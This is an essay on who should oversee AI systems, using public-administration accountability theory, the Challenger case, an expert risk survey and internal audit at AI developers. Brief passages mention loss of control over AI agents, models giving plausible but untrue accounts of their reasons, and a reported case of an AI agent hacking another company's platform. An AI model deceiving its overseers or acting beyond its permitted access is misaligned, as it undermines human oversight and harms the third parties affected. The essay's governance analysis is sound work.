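# Who should oversee AI systems: matching internal, external, legal, professional and political accountability to different risks

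## What accountability is and the four basic ways to arrange it

Overseeing an AI system means watching how people build and use it, and being able to step in when they do it badly. A company's managers can do this, as can outside auditors, regulators, courts, professional associations and parliaments. These bodies do not all see the same things, and some have much more power than others to force changes. Scholars of public administration studied this problem for decades before AI made it pressing, mostly under the name of accountability, and writers on AI governance have borrowed much of their vocabulary.

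Many people may have a claim to an explanation when a decision made with AI goes wrong. Suppose a city's benefits office uses an AI model to flag claims that look fraudulent. The software company that built the model is the developer, and the office is the deployer because it uses the model in its own decisions. The model flags a woman who has done nothing wrong, a caseworker accepts the flag without checking, and her rent money stops for two months.

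The woman can ask why, though perhaps nobody has to answer her. The caseworker's supervisor can ask why nobody checked. The head of the office can ask the company why its model fails on claims like hers, and the contract may oblige the company to reply. If she sues, a court can ask, and if she complains, a regulator or an ombudsman (an official who investigates citizens' grievances) can too. The office's statisticians may have to defend the model to others in their field. City councillors can summon the head of the office, and a local newspaper can print the story and ask for comment.

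### An obligation to explain, to someone who can act on the answer

Much of the AI literature has adopted Mark Bovens's definition of what these relations have in common. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum". The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A plainer word for the forum is "overseer", the person or body to whom the actor owes the account.

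The relationship has three stages. In the first, information, the benefits office tells a council committee how it uses the model and how often the flags turn out wrong. After a failure, it has to give reasons as well as figures. In the second, debate, the committee can challenge the figures or ask whether the office should be doing this at all. In the third, judgement, the committee may approve or condemn. Bovens counts fines, disciplinary measures and criminal penalties among the possible consequences of a bad verdict, but also unwritten ones, such as a call for a minister's resignation or the discomfort of explaining oneself in front of television cameras. He also counts a veto, by which the overseer blocks or amends the actor's decision.

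Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires possible consequences for the actor or only reporting and debate. Bovens thinks it requires the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is merely passing on information. The overseer need not impose the consequences itself. Many audit offices can expose waste but cannot make anyone stop it; parliament then presses the minister, who presses the agency. An AI company that voluntarily invites an auditor in could also meet this definition, since Bovens allows for self-imposed obligations, but only if the auditor can ask questions and reach a judgement that could have consequences for the company.

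Accountability requires more than transparency. If the benefits office posts its model's code and error rates on its website, anyone may look, but nobody in particular has the job of looking, and the office need not respond to what they find. Bovens treats such openness as a precondition for accountability, useful because it can give overseers the information they need. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (Nguyen, Lins and colleagues, 2024), a review of 67 articles on the subject, draws a similar distinction, using Wieringa's earlier contrast between transparency as "see for yourself how it works" and accountability as "let me tell you how it works, and why".

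Responsibility differs in another way, because a person can bear it alone. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi point out in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* that moral responsibility may rest only on someone's own view of what they did. Accountability, however, needs scrutiny from outside. Either can exist without the other. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay for damage even though nobody there did anything blameworthy, and an engineer may feel guilty for years about an error that no one ever asks about.

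Accountability is also narrower than control. Orders, budgets and laws direct people in advance, but do not in themselves oblige anyone to explain their actions. If a rule forbids the benefits office to stop a payment without a human check, the rule is a form of control, and accountability means making a manager who ignored it explain why. In practice accountability also helps to control behaviour, since people who expect awkward questions later tend to adjust what they do now.

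Before anyone can demand an account, they have to know who owes it. The company trained the model, the office decided how suspicious a claim must look to be flagged, and the caseworker clicked "accept", so each can blame the others. Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands. Nguyen and colleagues find the same problem in AI, and Novelli and colleagues add that the opaque and unpredictable outcomes of AI systems have similar consequences, because they make it hard to trace what caused a failure.

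Bovens describes several ways to decide who should answer for an organisation's conduct. An overseer can hold the whole organisation to account, which avoids much of the work of finding out who did what. But according to Bovens (2005), in *Public Accountability*, a penalty on a public body may come too late, hurt the innocent along with the guilty, or fall on the taxpayer. The overseer can instead call the person at the top, who then questions those below, though vital information often reaches the top late or incomplete. Making any one member answer for everybody is quick, but outside small collegiate bodies it is hard to reconcile with ordinary ideas of guilt. Judging each person by their own contribution is fairest, but it requires the overseer to know what happened inside the organisation.

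### Two questions and four types

Once it is clear who must answer, the remaining questions are to whom and how tightly. In the best-known scheme, set out in *Accountability in the Public Sector*, the American public administration scholars Barbara Romzek and Melvin Dubnick (1987) distinguished four types of accountability that public agencies use to cope with what others expect of them. Imperial explains the two questions that generate these types in *Accountability*, a set of lecture notes for public administration students.

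One question is about the source of control, meaning whether the power to direct or judge the actor lies inside its organisation, as with the caseworker's supervisor, or outside it, as with a court. The other is about the degree of control, or how closely and forcefully the overseer can direct the actor. A supervisor can tell the caseworker what to do this afternoon, but voters cannot. Combining the two questions gives a table with four cells, each based on a different relationship between people.

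| | Close control | Loose control |
|---|---|---|
| **Source inside the organisation** | Hierarchical: superior and subordinate | Professional: layperson and expert |
| **Source outside the organisation** | Legal: lawmaker and those whom the law binds | Political: representative and constituents |

Hierarchical accountability, which Romzek and Dubnick call "bureaucratic", depends on rank. Superiors set priorities, write the operating procedures and supervise closely, and subordinates follow instructions. In the benefits office, a manager might order caseworkers to check every flag by hand, and might read a sample of their files each Friday.

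Legal accountability involves equally close control, but from outside the organisation. An outsider makes rules that the organisation must follow, or holds a contract with it, and can impose formal sanctions for a breach. For example, a court can order the office to repay the woman. The office can also hold the company that sold it the model to account by invoking a penalty clause in their contract. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous of the types because courts apply detailed standards that statutes and precedents have already set.

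Probably no manager in the benefits office can check the statistics behind the model, so they have to trust the people who can. This deference to experts is the core of professional accountability. Experts accept that they must answer for their work but insist on latitude in how they do it. Suppose the office's senior statistician refuses to approve the model because its error rate for single parents doesn't meet the standards of her field, and the director, who lacks the expertise to dispute this, accepts her decision. This is professional control, even though the director outranks her.

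Political accountability requires officials to respond to their constituents, who may be elected politicians, voters or the public that a decision affects. This raises the difficult question of whether an official represents the public or the politician who appointed them. A council committee that summons the head of the benefits office can embarrass her and may hold the matter against her when it considers her budget, but it will not usually tell her staff what threshold to use for flagging a case.

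### The Challenger accident

Romzek and Dubnick applied the four types to the space shuttle Challenger disaster. On 28 January 1986, the shuttle exploded in flight after a seal failed in a joint of one of its solid rocket boosters, and all seven crew members died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), from the inquiry into a later shuttle loss, recounts that engineers had already seen hot gas erode the rubber O-rings in these joints on earlier flights. In January 1985, after a shuttle had stood on the pad through three exceptionally cold nights, they found that gas had eroded the primary ring and reached the backup. They realised they needed data on how cold affected erosion, but the work remained a low priority. On the eve of the Challenger launch, the weather was cold again and they still had no test data. Managers judged the risk acceptable despite their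 engineers' objections.

Those objections went up the ordinary chain of command. Roger Boisjoly, a seal expert at the contractor Morton Thiokol, emphasized this in an account on the Online Ethics Center's website. He quoted one person who had told his boss his position and taken it no further, because what the boss did next was "his prerogative".

A presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, concentrated on technical and managerial causes. Romzek and Dubnick thought this too narrow. They argued that many of NASA's technical and managerial problems came from trying to meet legitimate demands from politicians and from its own hierarchy. In their view, pursuing political and bureaucratic accountability distracted NASA from its main strength, the professional standards it had relied on in the 1960s. They warned that the reforms then under way pushed further in the same direction and were as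 likely to make matters worse as better.

The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 gives some support to this. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that compromises between the White House and NASA headquarters had turned a research agency into something more like a business, where schedules and cost targets mattered as much as safety. It also found that the organisational failings behind the loss of Challenger were still present. But its explanation differs somewhat from what Romzek and Dubnick's warning suggests. In its account, NASA had made many of the changes the Rogers Commission recommended, and managers under pressure from government later undid them.

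Other findings of the Board are harder to fit to the 1987 argument, and they make "leave it to the experts" too simple a lesson to draw from the case. Engineers as well as managers had come to treat the erosion as normal. After the first incident they concluded that the design could tolerate the damage, and each safe flight then became a reason to accept a little more of it. In the month before the launch, the joint dropped out of the problem-reporting system. Professional control had therefore helped to get the flaw approved over several years, as well as losing out to politics and rank. The Board also complained that staff cuts had weakened NASA's supervision of its contractors just as the agency came to depend more on their engineering judgement, which suggests too little hierarchical control rather than too much.

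Later scholars have tended to emphasize production pressure, the push to get results fast and cheaply. Schwartz and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, in *Managerial Values and Accountability Pressures* (2004), read Romzek and Dubnick's study this way. They also point out that none of the four types has a fixed purpose, which the table doesn't show. Superiors and politicians can insist on speed or on safety, and a contract can reward either.

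Their own study of Israeli banks shows the same pressure producing nearly the opposite displacement. At NASA the experts had too little say on the night that mattered, while in Israel officials with strong legal powers deferred to the experts for too long. For eleven years the leading banks pushed up the price of their own shares, until the market collapsed in 1983. The Supervisor of Banks had 140 staff and the legal power to restrict directors and managers, but supported a "limited" manipulation because it eased the banks' shortage of capital. Regulators trusted the bankers' professional judgement at first, and by the time they saw the danger, stopping the manipulation had become politically difficult.

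### Degrees of control, from asking to punishing

"Close" and "loose" are crude measures of control. A council committee and a newspaper both exercise loose control from outside, but only the committee may be able to compel a witness to appear. Splitting the degree of control into six ranked powers is more useful.

| Power | What the overseer can do | In the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Put questions and expect an answer | A councillor asks how many flags were wrong |
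| Inspect | Examine records, staff and systems directly | An auditor runs the model on old claims |
| Publish | Make the findings public | The ombudsman issues a report that names the office |
| Require changes | Order the actor to do something differently | The director orders a human check of every flag |
| Stop | Halt the training, release or use of the system | A court suspends use of the model |
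| Punish | Impose a penalty for past conduct | A regulator fines the office |

The lower rungs serve Bovens's stages of information and debate. From "publish" upwards, the overseer imposes consequences, even if only through bad publicity. Novelli and colleagues instead distinguish four goals that accountability can serve: compliance with standards, reporting, oversight and enforcement. They observe that policymakers often pursue some of these and neglect the rest. For instance, an ombudsman may monitor officials and recommend improvements without the power to enforce them.

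An overseer may therefore hold a high rung and lack a lower one. A court can award damages against a developer even if no judge has examined the model, and a journalist can publish without any right to inspect. The top rung, punishment, comes after the event, so when nobody can undo the harm, stop authority (the power to halt a system, as opposed to advising against it) is more useful than a fine.

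Overseers do not always use the powers they hold, as the Israeli regulators showed. In *Living Accountability*, a lecture that looks back over three decades of her research, Romzek (2015) calls this "uneven practice". Her example is the US patent office, where some of the roughly 4,000 staff who worked from home repeatedly lied about their hours. When supervisors found evidence and asked for the records, senior officials rebuffed them, and few of those who lied faced discipline.

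Heavier accountability can also make decisions worse. Bovens describes a 1978 experiment by the psychologists Adelberg and Batson, who asked people to divide a scholarship fund too small for all the qualified applicants. Participants who knew they would have to justify their choices gave everyone about the same amount, which left most students with too little to continue their studies. Those who expected no scrutiny gave the neediest enough and the others nothing. A later review by Lerner and Tetlock found that people think most self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and process. An overseer who wants a particular outcome tends to get poorer reasoning. These findings are a reason not to assume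 that heavier accountability always improves decisions about AI, although dividing scholarships in a laboratory is quite different from deciding whether to release a model.

### Where the table fits badly

Romzek and Dubnick wrote about public agencies, and Bovens likewise set aside the managers of purely private organisations. Their categories fit the benefits office well enough, but they fit the company that sold it the model less well. The office answers to a mayor, who answers to voters, while the company answers to a board and shareholders. Legislators can question the company's executives and newspapers can shame them, but politicians who want the company to behave differently will usually have to pass a law, which is legal rather than political control. The political cell of the table therefore contains rather little for a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable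 general-purpose AI models. The scheme is still useful for private firms. Schwartz and Sulitzeanu-Kenan apply it to banks without much difficulty, describing hierarchical control inside the bank and legal control from outside.

Professional accountability can be internal or external. Romzek and Dubnick class it as internal because the experts are the organisation's own employees. Bovens focuses on the professional associations and disciplinary tribunals that enforce a field's standards, which are external. The difference matters in a dispute because an employer can overrule its own statistician but not a tribunal.

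Outside assessors, meaning auditors and evaluators from another organisation who examine an AI system or its developer, do not fit into any single cell. Bovens puts public auditors and inspectors in a separate category, "administrative" accountability. He calls the relation diagonal because they usually report to a parliament or a minister but stand outside the chain of command, and some have no power to compel anyone. An assessor hired by a company is even harder to place, because the company pays the assessor and often decides what the assessor can see.

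## Describing the risk before choosing the overseer

A single AI system usually poses several risks, and an overseer who suits one may be useless for another. The benefits office's fraud model can wrongly flag honest claimants. These errors happen often, leave records, and cost people money that the office can repay. The same system could also leak claimants' medical details to criminals. That might happen once in ten years or never, and no court order would get the details back. Asking only who should oversee "the model" misses this difference.

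Six questions can help an organisation describe a risk before it chooses an overseer. They combine ideas from accountability research, risk management and recent legal writing on AI, but no published framework lists them together. There is no evidence yet that organisations which ask them choose better overseers.

### Six questions

A description of the risk should state who can see the evidence. If the evidence is inside an organisation, in test results or system logs, the overseer should work there or have a legal right to inspect it. If anyone can see it, as when a chatbot insults its users, journalists and politicians can achieve a good deal from outside, even with little control over the organisation.

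Evidence is often scattered among the companies that supply and use an AI system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study partly funded by Microsoft, describes how. The developer knows the model's limitations but not how customers will use it. Firms that adapt the model for a particular use often have less technical skill. The bank or office that uses it understands its own work best but may never hear about failures the developer discovered. Some risks appear only when parts of the system interact. An overseer with access to just one of these companies will therefore miss some of the evidence, and will usually need a law or a contract to make the others share what they know.

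The choice of overseer depends partly on how fast harm follows the first sign of a problem. A council committee that meets monthly can deal with a slow rise in wrong flags, but not with an AI agent (a system that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal without approval for each one) that is already sending payments to the wrong people. Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the event stops being effective for managing risks of this kind. When harm is fast, someone close to the system needs the authority to stop it, and outsiders have to do most of their work in advance. Britain takes this approach to self-driving vehicles through the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which sets up certification schemes that include, in effect, a driving test for the vehicle.

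If a harm can be undone, an overseer can wait, learn from mistakes and order compensation, so courts and complaints bodies may be enough. If it can't be undone, the overseer needs close control before the harm occurs, including the power to refuse permission. The worse the permanent harm, the stronger the case for giving that power to someone outside the organisation, because insiders lose out from a delay, while outsiders would suffer much of the harm from a disaster.

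The choice of overseer depends partly on whether the harm is frequent enough to measure. An office that processes thousands of claims a month can count its errors, so a manager or regulator can set a target and enforce it. This doesn't work for rare disasters, because there may be none to count. A system with a 5% chance of causing a disaster each year still has about a 60% chance of getting through ten years without one (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), and by then many people will have concluded that it is safe. NASA's engineers made a similar mistake about the shuttle's seals. For rare harms the overseer has to rely on expert judgement, which suggests professional accountability, but with somebody outside the expert group who can challenge the experts' judgement.

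The choice of overseer depends partly on whether the people harmed know about it and can complain. A woman whose benefit stops will notice, but a job applicant whom a model ranked 200th will probably never find out. Courts, ombudsmen and newspapers rely heavily on complaints, so they suit the first case better. In the second, the overseer needs the power to inspect, because it has to look for harm without waiting for a complaint.

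The choice of overseer depends partly on whether the overseer could itself cause the harm or profit from it. A manager may have a bonus that depends on the launch date, and a government may want the surveillance tool that it is supposed to regulate. In such cases, control should come from outside the body that has the interest. Being outside the company isn't always enough, because an outsider can have an interest too, as Israel's Supervisor of Banks did.

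The answers can conflict. When an AI agent acts quickly, only the company that runs it may be able to notice trouble and act in time, but the company also loses money whenever it stops the agent. One solution is to give insiders the authority to stop the system and have an outsider with legal powers check whether they used it when they should have.

### The questions applied to five risks

These are rough answers for typical cases, and a particular system may differ.

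| Risk | Who sees the evidence? | How fast, and can it be undone? | Can anyone measure it? | Do those harmed know? | Who has an interest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | The deployer, in its decision records | Slow; partly | Yes | Seldom | Deployers save money by automating decisions |
| Unsafe products | Users, and the developer through logs and complaints | Varies; not injuries or deaths | Usually | They know of the injury but not always the cause | Developers profit from sales |
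| Misuse for weapons or cyberattack | Developers, cloud companies and intelligence agencies | Fast; often not | Cyberattacks yes, mass-casualty weapons no | They know of the attack but rarely of the AI's part in it | Some states build such weapons themselves |
| Loss of control over AI agents | The company running the agents | Possibly within minutes; perhaps not | Small failures yes, catastrophes no | Perhaps only late | Developers gain from early release |
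| Concentration of power | Scattered among firms and governments | Over years; hard once entrenched | There is no single event to count | Many notice, but few can bring a complaint | Governments may gain too |

The risk of discrimination favours oversight by an outside body that can inspect the deployer's records without waiting for a complaint. Legal accountability suits unsafe products because injured users can sue and a regulator can base standards on a reasonable number of cases. Misuse for weapons needs close control by both the developer and government. The developer can block a suspicious account immediately, but it may need a government's secret intelligence to recognise a serious threat.

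Overseers of AI agents also have to be careful about what counts as an explanation. Reed and colleagues point out that a model asked for its reasons will produce a plausible account that may not be true. Overseers should therefore ask for logs and test results, and ask the people who run the agent to explain its behaviour. The danger is no longer hypothetical, as newspapers reported in July 2026 that an OpenAI agent had hacked another company's platform.

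Concentration of power is the hardest case. A company has little reason to restrain its own growth, and a government that depends on the company may not want to either, so the answers suggest several outside bodies that do not report to one another. This risk may also end up with no overseer at all, because it lacks a dramatic event to make anyone act. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* notes that policymakers respond quickly to cybersecurity and misuse but treat fairness and concentrated power with far less urgency.

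### What 272 experts thought

The largest attempt to rank AI risks by how much attention they deserve is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The researchers asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all.

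For each risk, participants spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this for two scenarios, one in which organisations and governments carried on as they were and one in which they made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

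With no new measures, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic measures, the average was lower for every risk but still above 5%. It stayed above 10% for five risks: the first three in the table below, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, existing practices | With pragmatic measures |
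|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing to build or release AI) | 16.6% | 7% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or the system's own behaviour, so the two categories overlap. The order of the risks matters little, since the 95% confidence intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and concentration of power (12.1% to 24.8%) overlap. On average severity, which also counts less severe harm, the top five risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. False information was fifth, although its chance of catastrophe was only 12.8%.

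These percentages summarise opinions and are not measured frequencies. Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, quotes co-author Peter Slattery: "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen". Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but Saeri and colleagues explain that the tournaments used stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths. The fall between the two scenarios is hard to interpret because each participant had to imagine what "pragmatic" measures would be.

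The definition of catastrophe is a bigger problem for anyone choosing an overseer. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society was flourishing. Another thought that AI-assisted financial scams had already passed the threshold. Thousands of small frauds and one engineered pandemic can therefore receive the same severity rating, though they differ on almost all of the six questions. The severity figures may help decide how much effort a risk deserves, but they are little help in choosing who should oversee it.

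The sample also affects the results. Of 826 experts whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 took part, and others signed up through a public form. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Participants estimated severity only for risks in their own fields, so the number qualified to judge ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. About 79% of participants came from Europe or North America. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company, and twelve for a government.

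Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data. But two of the many co-authors work there, and a bank that deploys AI has a stake in whether experts blame deployers or developers.

### Who the experts held responsible

Participants also rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). The actors were developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialised AI, deployers, providers of infrastructure such as cloud computing and data, "governance actors", users, and other people affected by AI. Responsibility combined capability (having the skills and resources to address the risk), obligation (being the one who should take the lead), and causal influence (contributing to the harm).

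Developers of general-purpose AI received median scores of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governance actors did for most of them. People affected by AI received 2 or 3 for most risks. Participants agreed most strongly on the developers' role for malicious use and for the safety of the systems themselves. They agreed less about the actors in the middle. In their results, the researchers describe users as at most moderately responsible, but in their discussion they describe users as moderately to highly responsible for many risks.

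In the written comments, participants assigned responsibility to different parties for different risks. On privacy, one participant gave the deployer the main responsibility because it chooses the suppliers, decides how long to keep data and makes promises to its customers. Another said that call centre operators, not chatbot makers, should look after workers displaced by chatbots. On biological weapons, a third gave the main responsibility to developers of specialised biology models. In general, these participants held developers responsible for dangers in the model itself and deployers responsible for dangers from how it was set up or used. The researchers chose the comments partly for their variety, so the comments illustrate the reasoning but don't show how many people shared it.

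For regulated industries, Reed and colleagues would instead keep the organisation that uses the AI as the main responsible party and add duties for its suppliers according to what each knows, controls and could prevent. Microsoft is one of those suppliers, which is a reason for caution, but the argument has merit where a bank or hospital decides what the system is for. The survey's high scores for general-purpose developers are more relevant to dangers that exist before any customer uses the model.

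A single score also doesn't show why an actor received it. A regulator might get a 5 because it ought to act, even if it lacks the staff to do so. One participant objected to scoring governance actors this way and rated them "minimally responsible" for AI fraud. This person argued that judges hold other people responsible for crimes but are not responsible for those crimes themselves. The participant was distinguishing actors who must account for their conduct from overseers who demand that account, two roles that the survey mixed.

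"Governance actors" covers anyone who makes or enforces laws, regulations, standards or guidelines, so a parliament, a regulator that can issue fines, and a committee that writes voluntary standards all share one score. Outside auditors and professional associations have no category of their own. The survey therefore supports giving someone outside the company a large role, but it can't show whether that should be a regulator, a legislature or a standards body.

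### The people exposed and the people responsible

The survey's clearest result is the gap between those who bear the risks and those whom experts expect to deal with them. Participants also rated each actor's vulnerability, meaning how exposed it was to a risk and how badly it would suffer. Users and other affected people had medians of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, while developers typically had medians of 3 or 4. Infrastructure providers scored 2 for most risks, but they were more exposed to environmental harm, cyberattacks, security flaws and dangerous capabilities.

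Such a gap is normal in dangerous industries. Airline passengers bear the risk of a crash, but nobody expects them to inspect the engines. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's own summary, explains that other industries bridge the gap with mandatory standards, enforcement, liability and a low public tolerance for risk, and that comparable arrangements for AI are new or missing. A developer that slows down to make its system safer bears the cost of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

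Governance actors may not correct this. Saeri and colleagues warn that competition gives developers a reason to press for weaker rules, so developers and governance actors, the two groups with the most responsibility, could weaken at the same time. The sixth question applies here too, and this is a reason not to rely on any one government body that wants its national AI industry to win.

The public's low scores come from participants' judgments about who should address each risk, and one participant explained that affected people lack the power to do so. People who cannot fix a problem may still be entitled to an explanation, so the low scores don't mean the public should have little part in oversight. Passengers' families can sue an airline and press politicians for an inquiry without knowing how to repair a plane. But they need a court or a legislature that can compel an answer, and where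 people don't know that AI has harmed them, they need someone to look for the harm on their behalf.

The researchers go further and call for regulation, liability, compulsory insurance and transparency rules. They did not ask survey respondents which measures would work, so the case for these measures depends on economic reasoning and the record of other industries.

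## Control inside the organisation that builds or uses the system

The people who see most of what an AI system does and can switch it off fastest usually work for the organisation that builds or uses it. Outside overseers depend on them for records and often for the first warning. Good internal control therefore matters even where an outsider makes the final decision.

### A named owner for each decision

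When the fraud model stopped an honest claimant's payments, the software company, the benefits office and the caseworker could each blame the others. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes to prevent this with a record that names one person for every consequential decision. Before it acts, the organisation records who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse the decision. It adds the outcome later.

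A release is the last of many decisions, so the record should also cover earlier ones, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. The challenger's pay and promotion should not depend on the decision going ahead. Each AI agent needs its own entry, because an agent can keep running long after the person who set it up has changed jobs. The entry should name an owner, state the agent's purpose in one line, limit its permissions to what that purpose requires and set an expiry date. Somebody should also test the power to stop, because Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an organisation can only claim to have this power until somebody has used or tested it.

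Naming one person can easily turn into scapegoating. The proposal tries to limit this by having reviewers judge whether the owner disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, whatever the outcome. The proposal acknowledges that the theories behind it don't show that it will work.

An organisation that runs several models also needs someone responsible for their combined effect. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), written by staff at the Spanish bank Santander, shows how lending models can each pass their own checks and still discriminate. Suppose two applicants are equally creditworthy and a model scores both at 70, but one has a short credit history, so her score is less certain. The model subtracts 15 points for uncertainty from her score and 5 from the other applicant's. With a pass mark of 60, the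 bank rejects her (55) and lends to the other (65). The check only tests whether people with the same final score get the same decision, so the model passes. If every model in the bank works this way, they all pass, and people with short credit histories are at a disadvantage across the whole bank.

These numbers are illustrative, and the paper offers a proof and simulations but no data from real lending. Still, the logic is hard to dispute. Someone has to be accountable for the bank's whole pattern of lending, as well as for each model.

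### Three lines and a board

Owners need other people to check them, and most listed companies divide this work into "three lines of defence". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could do the same. The paper covers roles and reporting in more detail than who can halt a system, so the last column below is partly inferred from the roles.

| | What they see | To whom they report | Can they stop anything? |
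|---|---|---|---|
| **Operating teams** (first line): research leads and product managers | The system itself, every day | Senior executives, who inform the board | Yes, their own projects |
| **Risk and compliance staff** (second line) | Largely what operating teams show them | The chief risk officer, who reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee | Only if the company gives them a veto |
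| **Internal audit** (third line) | In principle anything they ask for, but only at intervals | The board's audit committee | No, they can only alert the board |
| **Board of directors** | Reports from all of the above | Shareholders or a controlling foundation | Yes, by overruling or replacing executives |

In the benefits office, the claims manager runs the operating team, the council's lawyers and data protection staff advise and challenge her, and the council's internal auditor checks them all. But job titles can mislead. If lawyers decide whether a product complies with the law, instead of only giving opinions, they are part of the operating side and somebody else has to check them.

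Internal auditors are the most independent staff in the table, but they can only take a problem to the board, whose non-executive members work part-time. Operating teams can halt a system in minutes, but a halt also delays their own work. A company could narrow this gap between independence and the power to act quickly by giving its risk staff a veto over releases, or by letting any on-call engineer stop a test without asking permission.

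Banks have used the three lines model for decades, and critics in banking have found many faults with it. According to Schuett, risk staff who work too close to the people making the profits may come to share their appetite for risk, or may lack the skill to challenge them. They may also see only what the operating teams choose to show them, without noticing. Several layers of control can also make everyone feel safe, because people in each layer assume that another layer has checked.

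The evidence that the model works is thin. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals, 75% said that their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is a little more evidence for internal audit on its own. At multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. However, that study surveyed only 37 heads of audit and measured perceived rather than actual changes in risk.

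### Internal audit at frontier developers

"Internal audit" here means a permanent team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that boards need such a team because executives control most of what directors hear. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on the size of the risks.

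Frontier developers' safety frameworks commit them to pause if their safeguards are too weak for what a model can do. A pause would be very expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. An internal auditor could sit in on their meetings, interview staff, and ask which dangerous abilities the company chose not to test for. Staff could also raise concerns with the audit team in confidence. Judging from public information, Schuett thought no frontier developer had such a team.

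*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses what auditors could examine: the model itself, the systems around it (monitoring, access controls and incident response), or the company's governance (who makes decisions and who can override them). Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of governance are cheap and stay valid for longer, but they can miss what happens in practice. For example, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but still failed to patch a known vulnerability.

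A company can staff the audit team with its own employees, who know the organisation and can see confidential material without it leaving the company. Outsiders may then doubt that the company is assessing itself impartially. An outside firm looks more independent, but the company has to share sensitive material with it, and the firm may also be selling the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of audit who brings in specialists for particular jobs.

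The auditors' access to evidence limits what they can conclude. Organisation charts and policies show only what a company intends, so auditors also need interviews, incident records and system logs to find out what it does. If the company withholds the logs, the auditors should state openly that they can give only limited assurance.

Timing is a harder problem. Companies usually audit their riskiest areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out about every 110 days, so three could appear between audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. An automated system could audit continuously, but few audit teams have the skills to build one, and someone would still have to check it.

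The paper is a design study and reports no trial at an AI company. It acknowledges that internal audit could leak secrets, lose its independence and take up the time of the safety staff it is supposed to help. It leaves open which staffing arrangement works best, how to audit new kinds of safeguard, and how to divide the work among internal auditors, outside evaluators, safety teams and the board. The last question is the most serious for anyone assigning oversight, because a company could fill all four roles and still have nobody responsible for a particular risk. Schuett adds that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that very few people understand both auditing and AI.

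### Board committees, ethics boards and special owners

Internal audit is of little use if the board ignores its findings or cannot act on them. AI companies have tried several ways to strengthen oversight at the top, and these give overseers quite different powers.

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first it could only make recommendations, as Alger (2024) reported in *OpenAI Board establishes Safety and Security Committee*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its leaders, according to Roth, so he was helping to review decisions for which he was responsible. That September the company turned it into an independent committee with authority to delay launches, Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*. This gives people outside management real authority to stop a launch, but that doesn't help much when the danger arises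 earlier, while the company is still training or testing a model.

Ethics boards usually consist of outside experts who advise the company, and the company decides whether to follow their advice. In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member advisory council on AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it. The episode shows how easily a company can abolish such a board, but because the council did no work, we can't tell whether one would have restrained Google.

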